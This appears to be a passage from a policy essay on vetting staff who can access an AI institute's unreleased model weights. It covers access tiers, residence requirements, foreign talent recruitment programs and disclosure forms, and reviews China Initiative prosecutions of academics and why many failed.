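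In British terms, the first group needs something like the BPSS. The second needs something between that and SC, and the third would justify SC or DV if a government department agreed to sponsor it. In the SL5 draft, the 12 would be at level 5. They fit within RAND's limit of 20 and would satisfy most of the experts who wanted the low tens.

The 12 must include the researchers who need the weights for their work, every system administrator who could grant themselves permission to copy the weights, and anyone who can, without a second person's approval, alter the software between users and the file. Institutes can easily miss the administrators and software staff because their job titles don't mention AI models. The director does not need to be among the 12. Senior people tend to collect permissions as a mark of status, and each additional person with access gives hackers another account to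 steal.

A visiting researcher belongs in the same group as an employee with the same access. The institute can take into account checks already run by the visitor's home university, but it has to know what they covered. People in the largest group can also pose risks unrelated to their logins. For example, a maintenance contractor may need to enter the server room, and providing an escort is a cheaper way to handle that risk than conducting an interview.

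If the institute had skipped the first step and let all 72 people with model access copy the weights, it would have six times as many people to interview and rescreen. It would probably vet them less well, and it would needlessly ask 60 people about their debts.

Sorting people by their access to weights overlooks what they know. A later RAND report covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of the 228 may therefore know things worth stealing, and the institute should move a post up a group if its holder works on unpublished methods that a company has shared in confidence. It cannot do this for everyone with valuable ideas, or most of the scientists would soon be in the top groups.

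### Recent arrivals

British vetting also makes it harder for an institute to recruit from abroad. AISI can recruit technical staff of almost any nationality, but newcomers to Britain usually have to wait two years for a CTC or SC and ten for DV. The wait doesn't depend on the person's record, so someone who moved to London last year after a blameless career in Toronto normally cannot get a CTC, while someone with an old conviction and five years in Britain can at least apply.

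The likely reason is that vetting officials rely heavily on British police, credit and intelligence records, which contain little about a newcomer. Length of residence indicates how much the government can find out about someone, and having few records is not a sign of bad character. The rule can also affect British citizens who have spent years abroad. Long service does not prove much either, as the cases of Ding and the Japanese researcher showed.

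There is a reasonable argument for treating recent arrivals as a greater risk. A foreign state that wanted to place someone in an institute would find it much easier to send a new recruit than to wait ten years, and officials who cannot check newcomers' pasts cannot tell which of them a state has sent. The known cases are too few to settle whether recent arrivals pose more risk.

Limiting access first reduces the number of posts that a residence rule has to cover. At the example institute, a two-year residence requirement would cover 72 posts if it applied to everyone who works with unreleased models, but only 12 if it applied to those who can copy weights. A newcomer could then start by querying models and move to one of those 12 posts later. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access while vetting continues, provided that extra controls make up for the missing checks. An institute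 can also ask newcomers for police certificates from the countries where they have lived and speak to their former supervisors, though foreign documents are harder to verify.

None of this helps a visitor on a two-year fellowship who needs the weights themselves for research, because that person would qualify at about the time the fellowship ended. Institutes should at least state the rule clearly before anyone moves country for a job. AISI's careers page gives two years or more of residence as the usual requirement for SC, but its advertisement for the security engineer says candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five. The advertisement refers applicants to the government's guidance for details, but that guidance gives no residence period for SC.

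## Asking about foreign talent programs and other outside ties

A residence rule shows how long officials could have observed someone, but it cannot reveal a second employer. Of the five convicted insiders described earlier, all but Anthony Levandowski had applied to or joined a Chinese talent program or, according to press accounts, held a post at a Chinese university. But most of the ties an institute finds by asking about outside work will be ordinary academic ones, so it has to know which answers matter.

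### How the programs work

A foreign talent recruitment program is a state-backed scheme that offers researchers abroad money, posts or laboratories in return for work or relocation. In China, a university or company usually finds the candidate and applies on their behalf. Government officials choose among the applicants, and those selected sign a contract with the university or company. The state pays part of the cost, and provinces and cities often add their own money.

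China created its talent programs because many of its best scientists had settled abroad. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) reports that 5.2 million Chinese had gone overseas to study by 2017 and 3.1 million had returned, mostly with bachelor's or master's degrees. People with doctorates were harder to attract. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2005, 90% were still in the United States ten years later.

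The Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to win such people back. The plan also accepted foreigners with no Chinese background. A US Senate subcommittee put the number of recruits at about 7,000 by 2017, or roughly one for every 450 students who had returned. Senior recruits typically received one million yuan (about $150,000) and several times that in research funds. Full-time participants had to spend at least nine months a year in China. Part-time participants had to spend only two, so they could keep their jobs abroad. This part-time arrangement caused most of the later disputes.

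In 2018, as American investigators began looking into participants, Chinese officials told institutions to stop using the plan's name, and lists of recruits disappeared from websites. Reuters reported in 2023 that a program called Qiming, under China's industry ministry, had replaced the plan. Qiming offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. China does not publish the names of Qiming's recruits, so there is no reliable count.

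A questionnaire that lists talent programs by name can miss one that has been renamed. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, names six programs it considers a threat in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The six include Thousand Talents but not Qiming, which could fall only under a general clause at the end of the list. An applicant who had joined Qiming could truthfully deny having belonged to any of the six. A form should therefore describe the kind of arrangement the employer wants to know about and give program names only as examples.

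### Ordinary offers and troubling terms

Much recruitment is open. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, left the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a new AI institute for chemistry and materials at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His move was public, according to The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026). Leaving for a better salary or a larger laboratory is not misconduct, though the former employer may regret the loss.

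Conflicts usually arise when someone keeps both jobs. According to US prosecutors, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber signed a Thousand Talents contract for up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In return, he was to work for a Chinese university for at least nine months a year and to apply for patents and publish papers in its name. That would have been hard to do while working full time at Harvard. A jury later convicted him of lying about the arrangement.

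The Senate subcommittee found other contracts that assigned inventions to the Chinese host, required recruits to bring in colleagues or forbade them to reveal the terms. These clauses cause different harms. If a researcher hides a second post, two employers may be paying for the same hours. If the researcher runs a duplicate laboratory, a funder may pay for work that the other team is already repeating, perhaps with the same unpublished data. A patent clause can give the host an invention that someone else paid for. Secrecy is the most serious problem, because an employer can't set limits on a second laboratory it doesn't know about.

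For an institute that holds model weights, a researcher's duplicate laboratory is probably a greater concern than a patent. A researcher who tests unreleased models in one city and builds models in another will carry methods between them, even without copying any files.

China has run the largest campaign of this kind, but other governments recruit too. The Pentagon's list includes Russia's Project 5-100, which paid for foreign researchers as part of an effort to raise Russian universities in the world rankings. *Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering prominent scientists about $72,000 a year to spend three weeks on campus and list the university as a second affiliation. The European Union set aside €500 million in 2025 to attract researchers from abroad. The US government's own strategy of August 2026 calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier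 global talent" (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

### The American definition

Congress tried to separate harmful programs from the rest in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The definition of a malign foreign talent recruitment program, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, has two parts, and an arrangement must meet both. First, someone abroad must offer the researcher compensation, which can be as little as free travel or an honorary title, in exchange for at least one of the following:

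- passing on non-public information or intellectual property without permission
- having to recruit others to the program
- taking a job or founding a laboratory or company abroad in breach of a federal grant's terms
- being unable to leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
- doing work that limits or substantially duplicates a federally funded project
- having to win research money from the foreign government for the foreign host
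- having to leave the home institution or US funder out of the acknowledgments, against the rules
- having to hide the arrangement from the employer or funder
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the grant's terms

Second, the sponsor must be a "country of concern", an organization based in one, or an institution or program on the Pentagon's lists. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the secretary of state can add others.

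Almost any Chinese employer meets the second part, so the decision about a job in China depends on the terms. The terms hardly matter in most other countries, where even a contract with a secrecy clause and a duplicate laboratory would normally fall outside the definition. Such a contract with a Saudi or French employer could harm an institute just as much. The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors say a Saudi royal was recruiting, suggest why an institute should ask about more than four countries.

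Three of the nine terms also depend on the rules of the grant. If those rules require a researcher to declare a foreign job, failing to declare it could make an otherwise acceptable job count as a malign program.

The broader category of "foreign talent recruitment program" covers nearly any paid arrangement with a foreign institution. *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024) therefore exempts many normal academic activities, including conferences, invited lectures, sabbaticals and visiting posts that don't conflict with the agency's interests. The exemptions do not apply if a listed institution or program funds or organizes the activity. The guidelines also mention the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and Japan's fellowships for young scientists as schemes that do not conflict with US interests.

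### Who has to declare what

Employees of US research agencies may not join any foreign talent program, even a benign one. Under the U.S. Code, university researchers on federal grants may belong to a benign program but not a malign one, and they must disclose any program they belong to. They must certify that they comply when they apply for a grant and every year afterward, and their university must certify that they have done so.

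The wider disclosure duties come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* 33, known as NSPM-33, which President Trump issued in January 2021. It requires agencies to collect four kinds of information from the lead researchers on federal projects:

- their employers and affiliations
- all other support for their research, including free laboratory space, equipment and visiting students whom someone else pays
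- programs sponsored by foreign governments that they have joined or applied to
- all other appointments, including unpaid and honorary ones

Researchers at government laboratories must declare the same things even if the government doesn't employ them, so the rule can cover visitors. Peer reviewers don't have to list their research support. Everyone covered must update the information at least once a year, and researchers must hand over the contract for a foreign program if their institution or funder asks for it. Agencies have since moved to common forms, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *OSTP Issues Updated Guidance to Support a Secure and Fair Research Ecosystem* (2024) presents as a way to find conflicting commitments and duplicated work.

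These duties are tied to federal funding, which leaves a gap at an AI institute. A system administrator who can copy the weights, or an engineer paid from the institute's core budget, may never appear on a grant application. At the example institute, some of the 12 people with the most dangerous access might therefore not have to declare anything to the federal government, while a mathematician with no access to unreleased models fills in the full form every year. The institute needs its own form for all 72 people who work with unreleased models.

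### One researcher's form

Suppose that the example institute is in the United States and takes federal grants. Anna Keller, an invented German researcher, is among the 60 people who can query unreleased models but not copy them. She spends her summers in Shenzhen. A good form would ask her the following:

| Question | Her answer | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| What posts do you hold elsewhere, including unpaid and honorary ones? | Visiting professor at Shenzhen University, each July and August since 2025 | Checks that the institute and its grants don't pay for the same months |
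| What do you receive, in money or in kind? | $20,000 a summer, flights, an apartment and two research assistants | Records the assistants as research support |
| Have you joined or applied to any program sponsored by a foreign government? | The university has nominated her for the Pearl River Talent Program, and the application is pending | Looks up the program, which is on the Pentagon's list |
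| Which laboratory do you work in? | A computer vision group | Confirms that it is separate from the university's defense laboratory, which is also on the list |
| What does the contract require on patents, publications, secrecy, recruiting and leaving? Please attach it. | The university owns patents from the summer work; she can leave with a month's notice; there is no secrecy clause | Reads the contract, in translation if necessary |
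| How does the work relate to what you do here? | Both concern the ways image models fail | Asks her supervisor whether she would be repeating unpublished work |

The summer post is probably acceptable. Her sponsor is in China, but none of the nine terms applies as long as she has declared the job and it doesn't breach her grants. The institute could approve it in writing, suspend her access to unreleased models while she is away and lend her a laptop with nothing sensitive on it. However, the institute should advise her to withdraw her pending application to the Pearl River program, which the Pentagon treats as malign, before she loses federal funding over it.

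If she could copy the weights, the institute might reasonably ask her to choose between that access and the summer job. It would have the same reason to ask the same of a colleague with a summer post at a rival company in California.

The questions are the same whatever her nationality, and none of them is about where her parents were born. Federal agencies must carry out these rules without targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin. Asking everyone the same questions about every country also works better, because a form aimed at Chinese-born staff would have missed Keller.

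Researchers also need to know what will happen to their answers. The institute should explain on the form who reads it and how to correct a mistake, and should promise the same leniency toward prompt, voluntary corrections as the US clearance guidelines. Researchers will stop declaring summer posts if the first person to declare one loses their job over it.

A clear question about outside ties is useful even when someone lies, because a false answer gives the employer grounds to withdraw access immediately, without first having to prove a theft. Ding, for example, hid two companies from Google and would probably have hidden them on a form as well.

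### Song-Chun Zhu

American politicians cite the case of Song-Chun Zhu more often than any other in AI. Zhu specializes in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He earned his first degree in China and a doctorate at Harvard, and became a full professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2006, according to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*. He joined a Chinese talent program in 2010. In 2020 he moved to Beijing to head Peking University's AI institute and the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

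*Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that projects he led in the United States received more than $30 million in federal grants over his career, including $1.2 million that the Defense Department awarded after he had moved. The figures come from a Newsweek investigation, *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, which also found that Pentagon money continued while he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and took a post at a Beijing university that supports military research. In January 2024, Republican leaders of two House committees demanded records from UCLA and the two agencies that had funded him.

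Funders did not keep track of Zhu's foreign ties. The National Science Foundation told Newsweek that it learned of risks in his foreign affiliations only near the end of his funding. Honest answers to a yearly question about outside posts would have given UCLA and the agencies a chance to check the Wuhan institute for duplicated work. These accounts do not make clear how much Zhu told UCLA.

The case does not show theft, and prosecutors have not charged him with a crime. The Defense Department replied that the grants supported many researchers, so the $30 million was not his alone. The $1.2 million awarded after the move was about 4% of that total. When he left, Congress had not yet barred grant holders from malign foreign talent programs, and NSPM-33 was not issued until some months later. Peking University publicly announced his appointment. Even a perfect disclosure system would not have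 stopped him from resigning and taking two decades of expertise with him.

It is also hard to say how typical he is. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls his circumstances "not atypical" and lists other prominent returnees, including the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for China and three had gone elsewhere. Across all fields, more scientists are leaving. A Stanford study counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

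### Enforcement in 2026

The Pentagon now applies the strictest published rules to university research. Its guide for reviewing grant proposals (Department of War, 2026) bars funding if a key researcher currently belongs to a malign foreign talent program. If the researcher belonged to one in the past five years, the department can still fund the project but must require measures to reduce the risk. Congress banned only current membership, and the department added the five-year period itself.

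The guide also requires such measures if a researcher's recent co-author belonged to a malign program, though co-authorship alone is not a reason to refuse funding. A scientist could face extra conditions because of a co-author's contract that they have never seen. Reviewers look for signs in publications, CVs, university websites and social media as well as in the forms.

The U.S. Code gives some protection to researchers whom an agency suspects. If the agency demands a researcher's contracts and finds a problem, it must show that its allegations are more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence). Where practicable, it must also let the researcher reply and appeal before it takes final action. An institute could adopt both rules at almost no cost.

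The most visible action of 2026 concerned universities' partnerships more than individual contracts. In August the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions on its list and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centers. They had to report by August 31, two weeks later, or risk losing federal research funds. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that the list had about 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, and that an unnamed official said Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the universities under review.

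DefenseScoop reported that the department did not explain how it chose the 30. Many had already appeared in investigations by a House committee on China, whose chairman welcomed the audits. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Her organization had helped the government write the first version of the list, and she told Hollingsworth that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She feared that the government would now hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

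In October the department announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some were precautionary and ended ties with organizations not on the list.

The announcement mentioned no stolen research, so the figures show how many ties universities cut but are little evidence of how much risk this removed. A university with two weeks to respond and its grants at stake has good reason to end harmless partnerships as well as harmful ones.

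### Are the programs a main channel for technology?

Many officials believe that foreign talent programs are attempts to acquire American-funded research. The Department of Energy's *DOE Definition of a Foreign Government Talent Recruitment Program* (2019) describes them this way, often as part of a national strategy to save money on basic science and invest in military technology. *Containment Breach*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examines Energy Department projects that involved what the committee calls China's technology-transfer apparatus. Contracts like Lieber's support part of this view, since a government that pays for laboratories and patents presumably expects to gain something from them.

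Most of what a foreign talent program gains from a recruit is probably lawful. Recruits bring skills, contacts and published knowledge, none of which a former employer owns. Before the ban took effect in 2024, American researchers on federal grants could generally join the programs if they made the required disclosures and followed the terms of their grants and jobs.

Universities often approved of researchers' foreign ties. ProPublica's *A Visionary Without a Country* follows the neuroscientist Joe Tsien, whose career began to flourish when American universities wanted Chinese partners and turned to professors educated in China for guidance. As relations between the countries worsened, universities came to condemn the same collaborations as "conflicts of commitment". Tsien's habit of skirting rules also contributed to his downfall. But a researcher who joined a program in 2010 with a dean's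 encouragement may have had no reason to think it needed hiding.

Nobody has measured how much participants took unlawfully. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2019 that the scale of foreign interference in research was poorly defined. In September 2026, Rice University won federal money for what Newsroom America calls the first national survey of foreign influence in American higher education.

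The theft cases are only limited evidence that the programs cause theft. Ding applied to a talent plan months after his main uploads, when he already had a company to promote. Gong had applied to talent programs for years while working elsewhere, but he took the files he was convicted over when he was leaving for a job at a competitor. Only the KAIST professor is known to have joined a program and passed on research during the same period. The cases also leave out the thousands of participants who stole nothing. Program membership therefore justifies reading a participant's contract, but it is only weak evidence of theft.

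## The China Initiative: how academics were charged and why many cases failed

US prosecutors did not need evidence of theft to charge researchers who had hidden their participation in a talent program. But several China Initiative cases failed because prosecutors could not prove that omitting information from a form was a crime.

### Launch and closure

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the initiative on November 1, 2018, and it began with a case of alleged corporate theft. On the same day, according to VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018), a grand jury indicted a Chinese state-owned company and a Taiwanese one on charges of stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The Taiwanese company pleaded guilty in 2020, and a judge acquitted the Chinese company in 2024.

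A Department of Justice fact sheet listed ten goals, including prosecuting trade secret theft, screening foreign investment and acting against unregistered agents of the Chinese government. Another was a strategy for dealing with "non-traditional collectors", officials' term for people such as university researchers whom China had drawn into passing on technology. John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, led the work with a senior FBI official and five US attorneys, who are the department's chief regional prosecutors.

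Scientists became frequent targets in 2019. In *'Overheated'* (Queen, 2021), John Hemann, who prosecuted early cases and later defended one of the scientists, described pursuing Chinese scientists as a "shortcut" for a government that was making no progress through diplomacy or regulation. Andrew Lelling, one of the five US attorneys, whose office had charged two of the best-known professors, wrote after leaving the post that the initiative had lost some of its focus.

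Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, ended the initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Olsen said he believed that real security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China. He also cited scientists' fears of prosecution over their grant applications. The department continued to prosecute theft for China's benefit without using the label. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the program under another name, but the Senate did not take it up.

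### Why the totals differ

Published counts of China Initiative cases vary widely, as this table shows.

| Source and date | Who is counted | Total | Outcomes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, September 2021 | People at academic institutions | 12 prosecutions | 4 convictions |
| Justice Department, September 2021 | Economic espionage and trade secret cases outside universities | 16 prosecutions | 4 convictions or guilty pleas |
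| Law360, September 2021 | Academics | 23 people indicted | More dismissals than convictions |
| MIT Technology Review, December 2021 | Defendants of all kinds | 77 cases, more than 150 defendants | About a quarter of defendants convicted |

The department gave its figures to the Los Angeles Times for *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*. MIT Technology Review reached a much larger total because it also included companies, alleged hackers and people accused of smuggling or of harassing Chinese exiles. It counted both cases and defendants, and a single case can have many defendants.

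The department counted 12 academics while Law360, a legal news service, counted 23, and this difference is harder to explain. The department may have left out visiting scientists accused of visa fraud, or hospital researchers. MIT Technology Review found that the department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative.

In November 2021 the department also removed several acquittals and dismissals from its official list of cases, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists. The group had counted 24 academics and government scientists, nine of them acquitted or cleared by a dismissal. The removals made the prosecutors' record look better to anyone who used the list afterwards.

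These totals do not give a success rate, because many cases were still open and some defendants in the theft and hacking cases were in China, where American police could not arrest them. By the department's figures, prosecutors had convicted a smaller share of defendants in the theft cases (4 of 16) than in the university cases (4 of 12). A low share of convictions alone does not prove that the charges were weak, and the reasons individual cases failed are better evidence.

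### Charges that needed no theft

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that someone stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government. Only two of the 23 academics whom Queen counted faced that charge. Most of the others faced some mixture of the following:

- **Wire fraud**, which here meant using email or another electronic message in a scheme to get grant money or a salary by deception. Prosecutors must prove an intent to deprive someone of money or property.
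- **False statements**, which means knowingly giving false information in a matter that a federal agency handles. The false information must also be material, meaning that it could influence a decision the agency has to make.
- **Visa fraud**, usually by hiding a link to the Chinese military.
- **Tax offenses**, such as leaving foreign income off a tax return or failing to report a foreign bank account.

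Prosecutors could win a conviction on any of these charges without showing that any technology was transferred. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, which gave defendants a strong reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge. In several cases, prosecutors accused a researcher of defrauding the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, of millions of dollars. They argued that an omission on the grant application made the resulting science worthless to the agency, even if the researcher had done all the funded work.

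That argument contributed to one of the longest prison sentences. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty in November 2020 to making a false statement on a grant application. He had already spent months in jail and asked the judge to release him. The judge instead sentenced him to more than three years, citing an NIH official's statement that all his research was tainted. Colleagues disputed this in letters to the court, but no jury weighed the claim because Zheng had pleaded guilty.

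### Charles Lieber

The case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with a Thousand Talents contract, succeeded because he lied when investigators asked him about it directly. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to join the program. The following year Harvard, relying on his account, gave NIH false information about his ties to a university in Wuhan.

Prosecutors had his contract and a video of his FBI interview, in which he admitted to bringing home cash from China and having a bank account there. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him of two false statement and four tax offenses. *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022) reported that he was then the only academic prosecutors had convicted at trial. Thomas judged that the evidence suggested he was reckless with his paperwork and with investigators,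 but did not show that he planned to exploit American institutions.

In April 2023 a judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. He also had to pay about $34,000 to the tax authorities. Prosecutors never accused him of giving secrets to China. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

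### Gang Chen

The FBI arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. A grand jury charged him with two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement on a tax return, according to *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). The fraud charges concerned Chinese posts and awards that he had not listed in his 2017 grant application to the Energy Department.

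Prosecutors also pointed to $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the money supported an agreement between the two universities, not a personal arrangement of Chen's. MIT paid for Chen's defense.

The case failed because the Energy Department, the supposed victim, did not think the omissions mattered. Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties* reported that a department official told prosecutors Chen had not been obliged to disclose the posts at the time, and that knowing about them would not have changed the decision to fund him. Prosecutors dropped every charge on January 20, 2022. Rachael Rollins, Lelling's successor, said new information about materiality had left prosecutors unable to meet their burden of proof.

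Prosecutors could have asked the Energy Department the same question before arresting Chen. He had turned down a deal that did not require a guilty plea because he feared it would not clear his name. By the time prosecutors dropped the case, his research group had broken up and he had little desire to apply for federal money again.

### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a specialist in laser manufacturing, worked at the University of Tennessee. From 2016 he also had a contract with a university in Beijing that paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. Every year, Tennessee asked him on a form whether any other organization employed him, and he answered no.

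NASA may not spend its money on joint work with China or a Chinese-owned company. It paid the University of Tennessee for two of Hu's projects, worth $60,000 and $50,000. In February 2020 a grand jury charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. Prosecutors argued that he had hidden his Beijing job so that the university would wrongly assure NASA that it was obeying the rule.

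Much of the evidence at trial helped Hu. He had sent his collaborators letters from two Chinese laboratories to include in his first NASA proposal, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were hiding his links to China. The collaborators removed the letters and told him that NASA did not allow such collaboration. Tennessee then told him that it believed the rule did not apply to its faculty. None of the contracts he worked under mentioned Chinese universities. His annual reports to Tennessee listed papers that named both of his employers, but the FBI's lead agent had not read all the reports.

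Hu's omission on the Tennessee form is harder to excuse, because the question was plain and he had a paid job. But the university's policy gave payments of more than $10,000 as an example of an interest to disclose, and the minimum under his contract was about $9,400 a year.

The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all six counts. In *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee rejected the fraud charges for two reasons. First, NASA had received the research it paid for, so Hu had not tried to deprive it of anything. Second, prosecutors had not shown that Hu knew his Beijing post broke the rule. The false statement charges failed because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the university's assurances to NASA were untrue.

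The case began as an espionage investigation. An FBI agent suspected Hu of belonging to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it in April 2018 and the agent believed him, but the investigation continued. The FBI watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The agent told university officials that Hu might have links to the Chinese military and later admitted that this was untrue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters*. The University of Tennessee fired Hu, a Canadian citizen, when he could not renew his work permit, and reinstated him after the acquittal.

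### Franklin Tao

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, came under suspicion because of an authorship dispute. A visiting scholar demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous accusation, then made more while posing as other people. Agents found no espionage, but they learned that he had applied for and won a Chinese government professorship at Fuzhou University.

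The evidence that Tao hid the professorship was strong. Fuzhou sent him draft contracts for a full-time job, though nobody produced a final one. He asked a Kansas colleague whether he could divide his time between two universities, but said the other one was in Germany. In September 2018 he left the outside work section of the university's annual form blank. He then spent most of the next eight months in China, where he had been trying to set up a laboratory.

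Prosecutors charged him with ten offenses and lost them in stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Before trial | Prosecutors dropped two charges |
| Jury verdict, 2022 | Not guilty on four charges, guilty on three of wire fraud and one of false statement |
| Trial judge, September 2022 | Acquittal on all three wire fraud charges |
| Appeals court, July 2024 | Acquittal on the false statement charge |

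The trial judge found no scheme to deprive the university or the funders of money or property. She sentenced Tao on the remaining charge to the time he had already spent in custody and two years of supervision.

That charge concerned the blank form, and the court decided the appeal based on when Tao submitted it. Kansas had last applied for federal money for his work in late 2017. By the time he submitted the form, both agencies had already approved those applications, and the university never made another. *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024) held that his answer could not have influenced a funding decision because the agencies had none left to make. The court split two to one. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that the agencies were then paying for Tao's research and would have wanted to know how he was spending his time.

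The judges in the majority assumed Tao's statement was false, so they did not find that he had been honest with his employer. A university could reasonably discipline a professor who invented a German job offer to conceal a Chinese one, even though his silence was not a federal crime.

### Five visiting scientists

In 2020 prosecutors accused five visiting Chinese researchers of lying about military service on their visa applications. Four worked at universities in California and one at Indiana University. Some of them came from medical institutions run by the Chinese military, which employs many civilian doctors and scientists. Applicants had to state on the visa form whether they had ever served in the military, and the researchers said they had not understood that their civilian jobs counted as service.

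Some FBI analysts shared their doubts. In an April 2021 report, two of them called the issue a "gray area" and concluded that links to the civilian branch were a weak sign of deception and an even weaker sign of someone passing on technology. Someone had also nominated an FBI unit for an award for the "high impact" of the arrests, but VOA reported that the unit's leader disagreed and withdrew the nomination. According to an internal document prompted by the nomination, only two of the cases might involve trade secrets and none had raised counterintelligence concerns.

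Defense lawyers received the April report just before the trial of Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis. They demanded a hearing on why prosecutors had not handed it over sooner. Prosecutors instead dropped all five cases on July 22 and 23, 2021. A Justice Department official told VOA that the draft analysis had led to defense requests that the department could not resolve before trial. The official added that most of the defendants would have faced a year or less in prison and had already spent that long in jail or on bail.

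One of the five, Guan Lei, was a computer science student visiting the University of California, Los Angeles. His supervisor told the FBI that Guan wrote code using public data and that the laboratory had nothing worth stealing. Guan spent about nine months in jail. The authorities also held his fiancée for nearly two months as a possible witness.

Guan's home university belongs to the Chinese military, so an institute that stores unreleased weights would have good reason to keep them from a visitor like him. It could give him access only to public models, without having to decide whether he had lied on a form.

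### Faults the cases share

Investigators relied on forms that universities had written for other purposes. Conflict-of-interest policies were mostly meant to identify financial interests that might bias research, as WilmerHale points out. In Tao's case, the National Science Foundation's conflict policy covered certain financial interests above $10,000 but not time commitments. Prosecutors offered no evidence that the Energy Department had a conflict policy. Researchers who wanted guidance often got contradictory answers, as Hu did.

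Agents sometimes failed to find information that researchers had supplied. Prosecutors accused Qing Wang, a geneticist, of hiding Chinese funding from NIH, and the Cleveland Clinic fired him the day after his arrest. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Wang's lawyer said he had disclosed the money in a part of the paperwork where NIH was not looking (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*).

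Investigators suspected Hu and Tao of spying, found nothing to support the suspicion and kept looking until they found an omission. Many professors with international careers have left something off a form. Finding an omission after settling on a suspect is therefore weak evidence that the original suspicion was right.

The argument that a funder loses nothing if it gets the research it paid for is weaker now than it was in 2021. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a painting contractor who had repaired structures in Philadelphia but lied about buying supplies from a disadvantaged business. The justices held that obtaining money through a material lie can be fraud even if the person did not intend to cause a financial loss. The judge's first reason for acquitting Hu would probably not protect a defendant today, but his second would, because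 prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false.

Disclosure rules are also clearer now. Tao applied for his Chinese professorship in July 2017, before Kansas submitted the two grant applications. Under the 2021 White House memorandum on research security, he would have had to declare it on both, and prosecutors would find it much easier to show that a false answer could have affected the agencies' decisions. Courts might therefore treat a similar omission differently today.

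### The case for the initiative

Defenders of the initiative can point to real thefts. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from American companies, including GE Aviation. He had arranged for a GE engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university, then asked the engineer for increasingly sensitive material. A judge sentenced him to 20 years. His method is relevant to any research institute because it began with an ordinary academic invitation.

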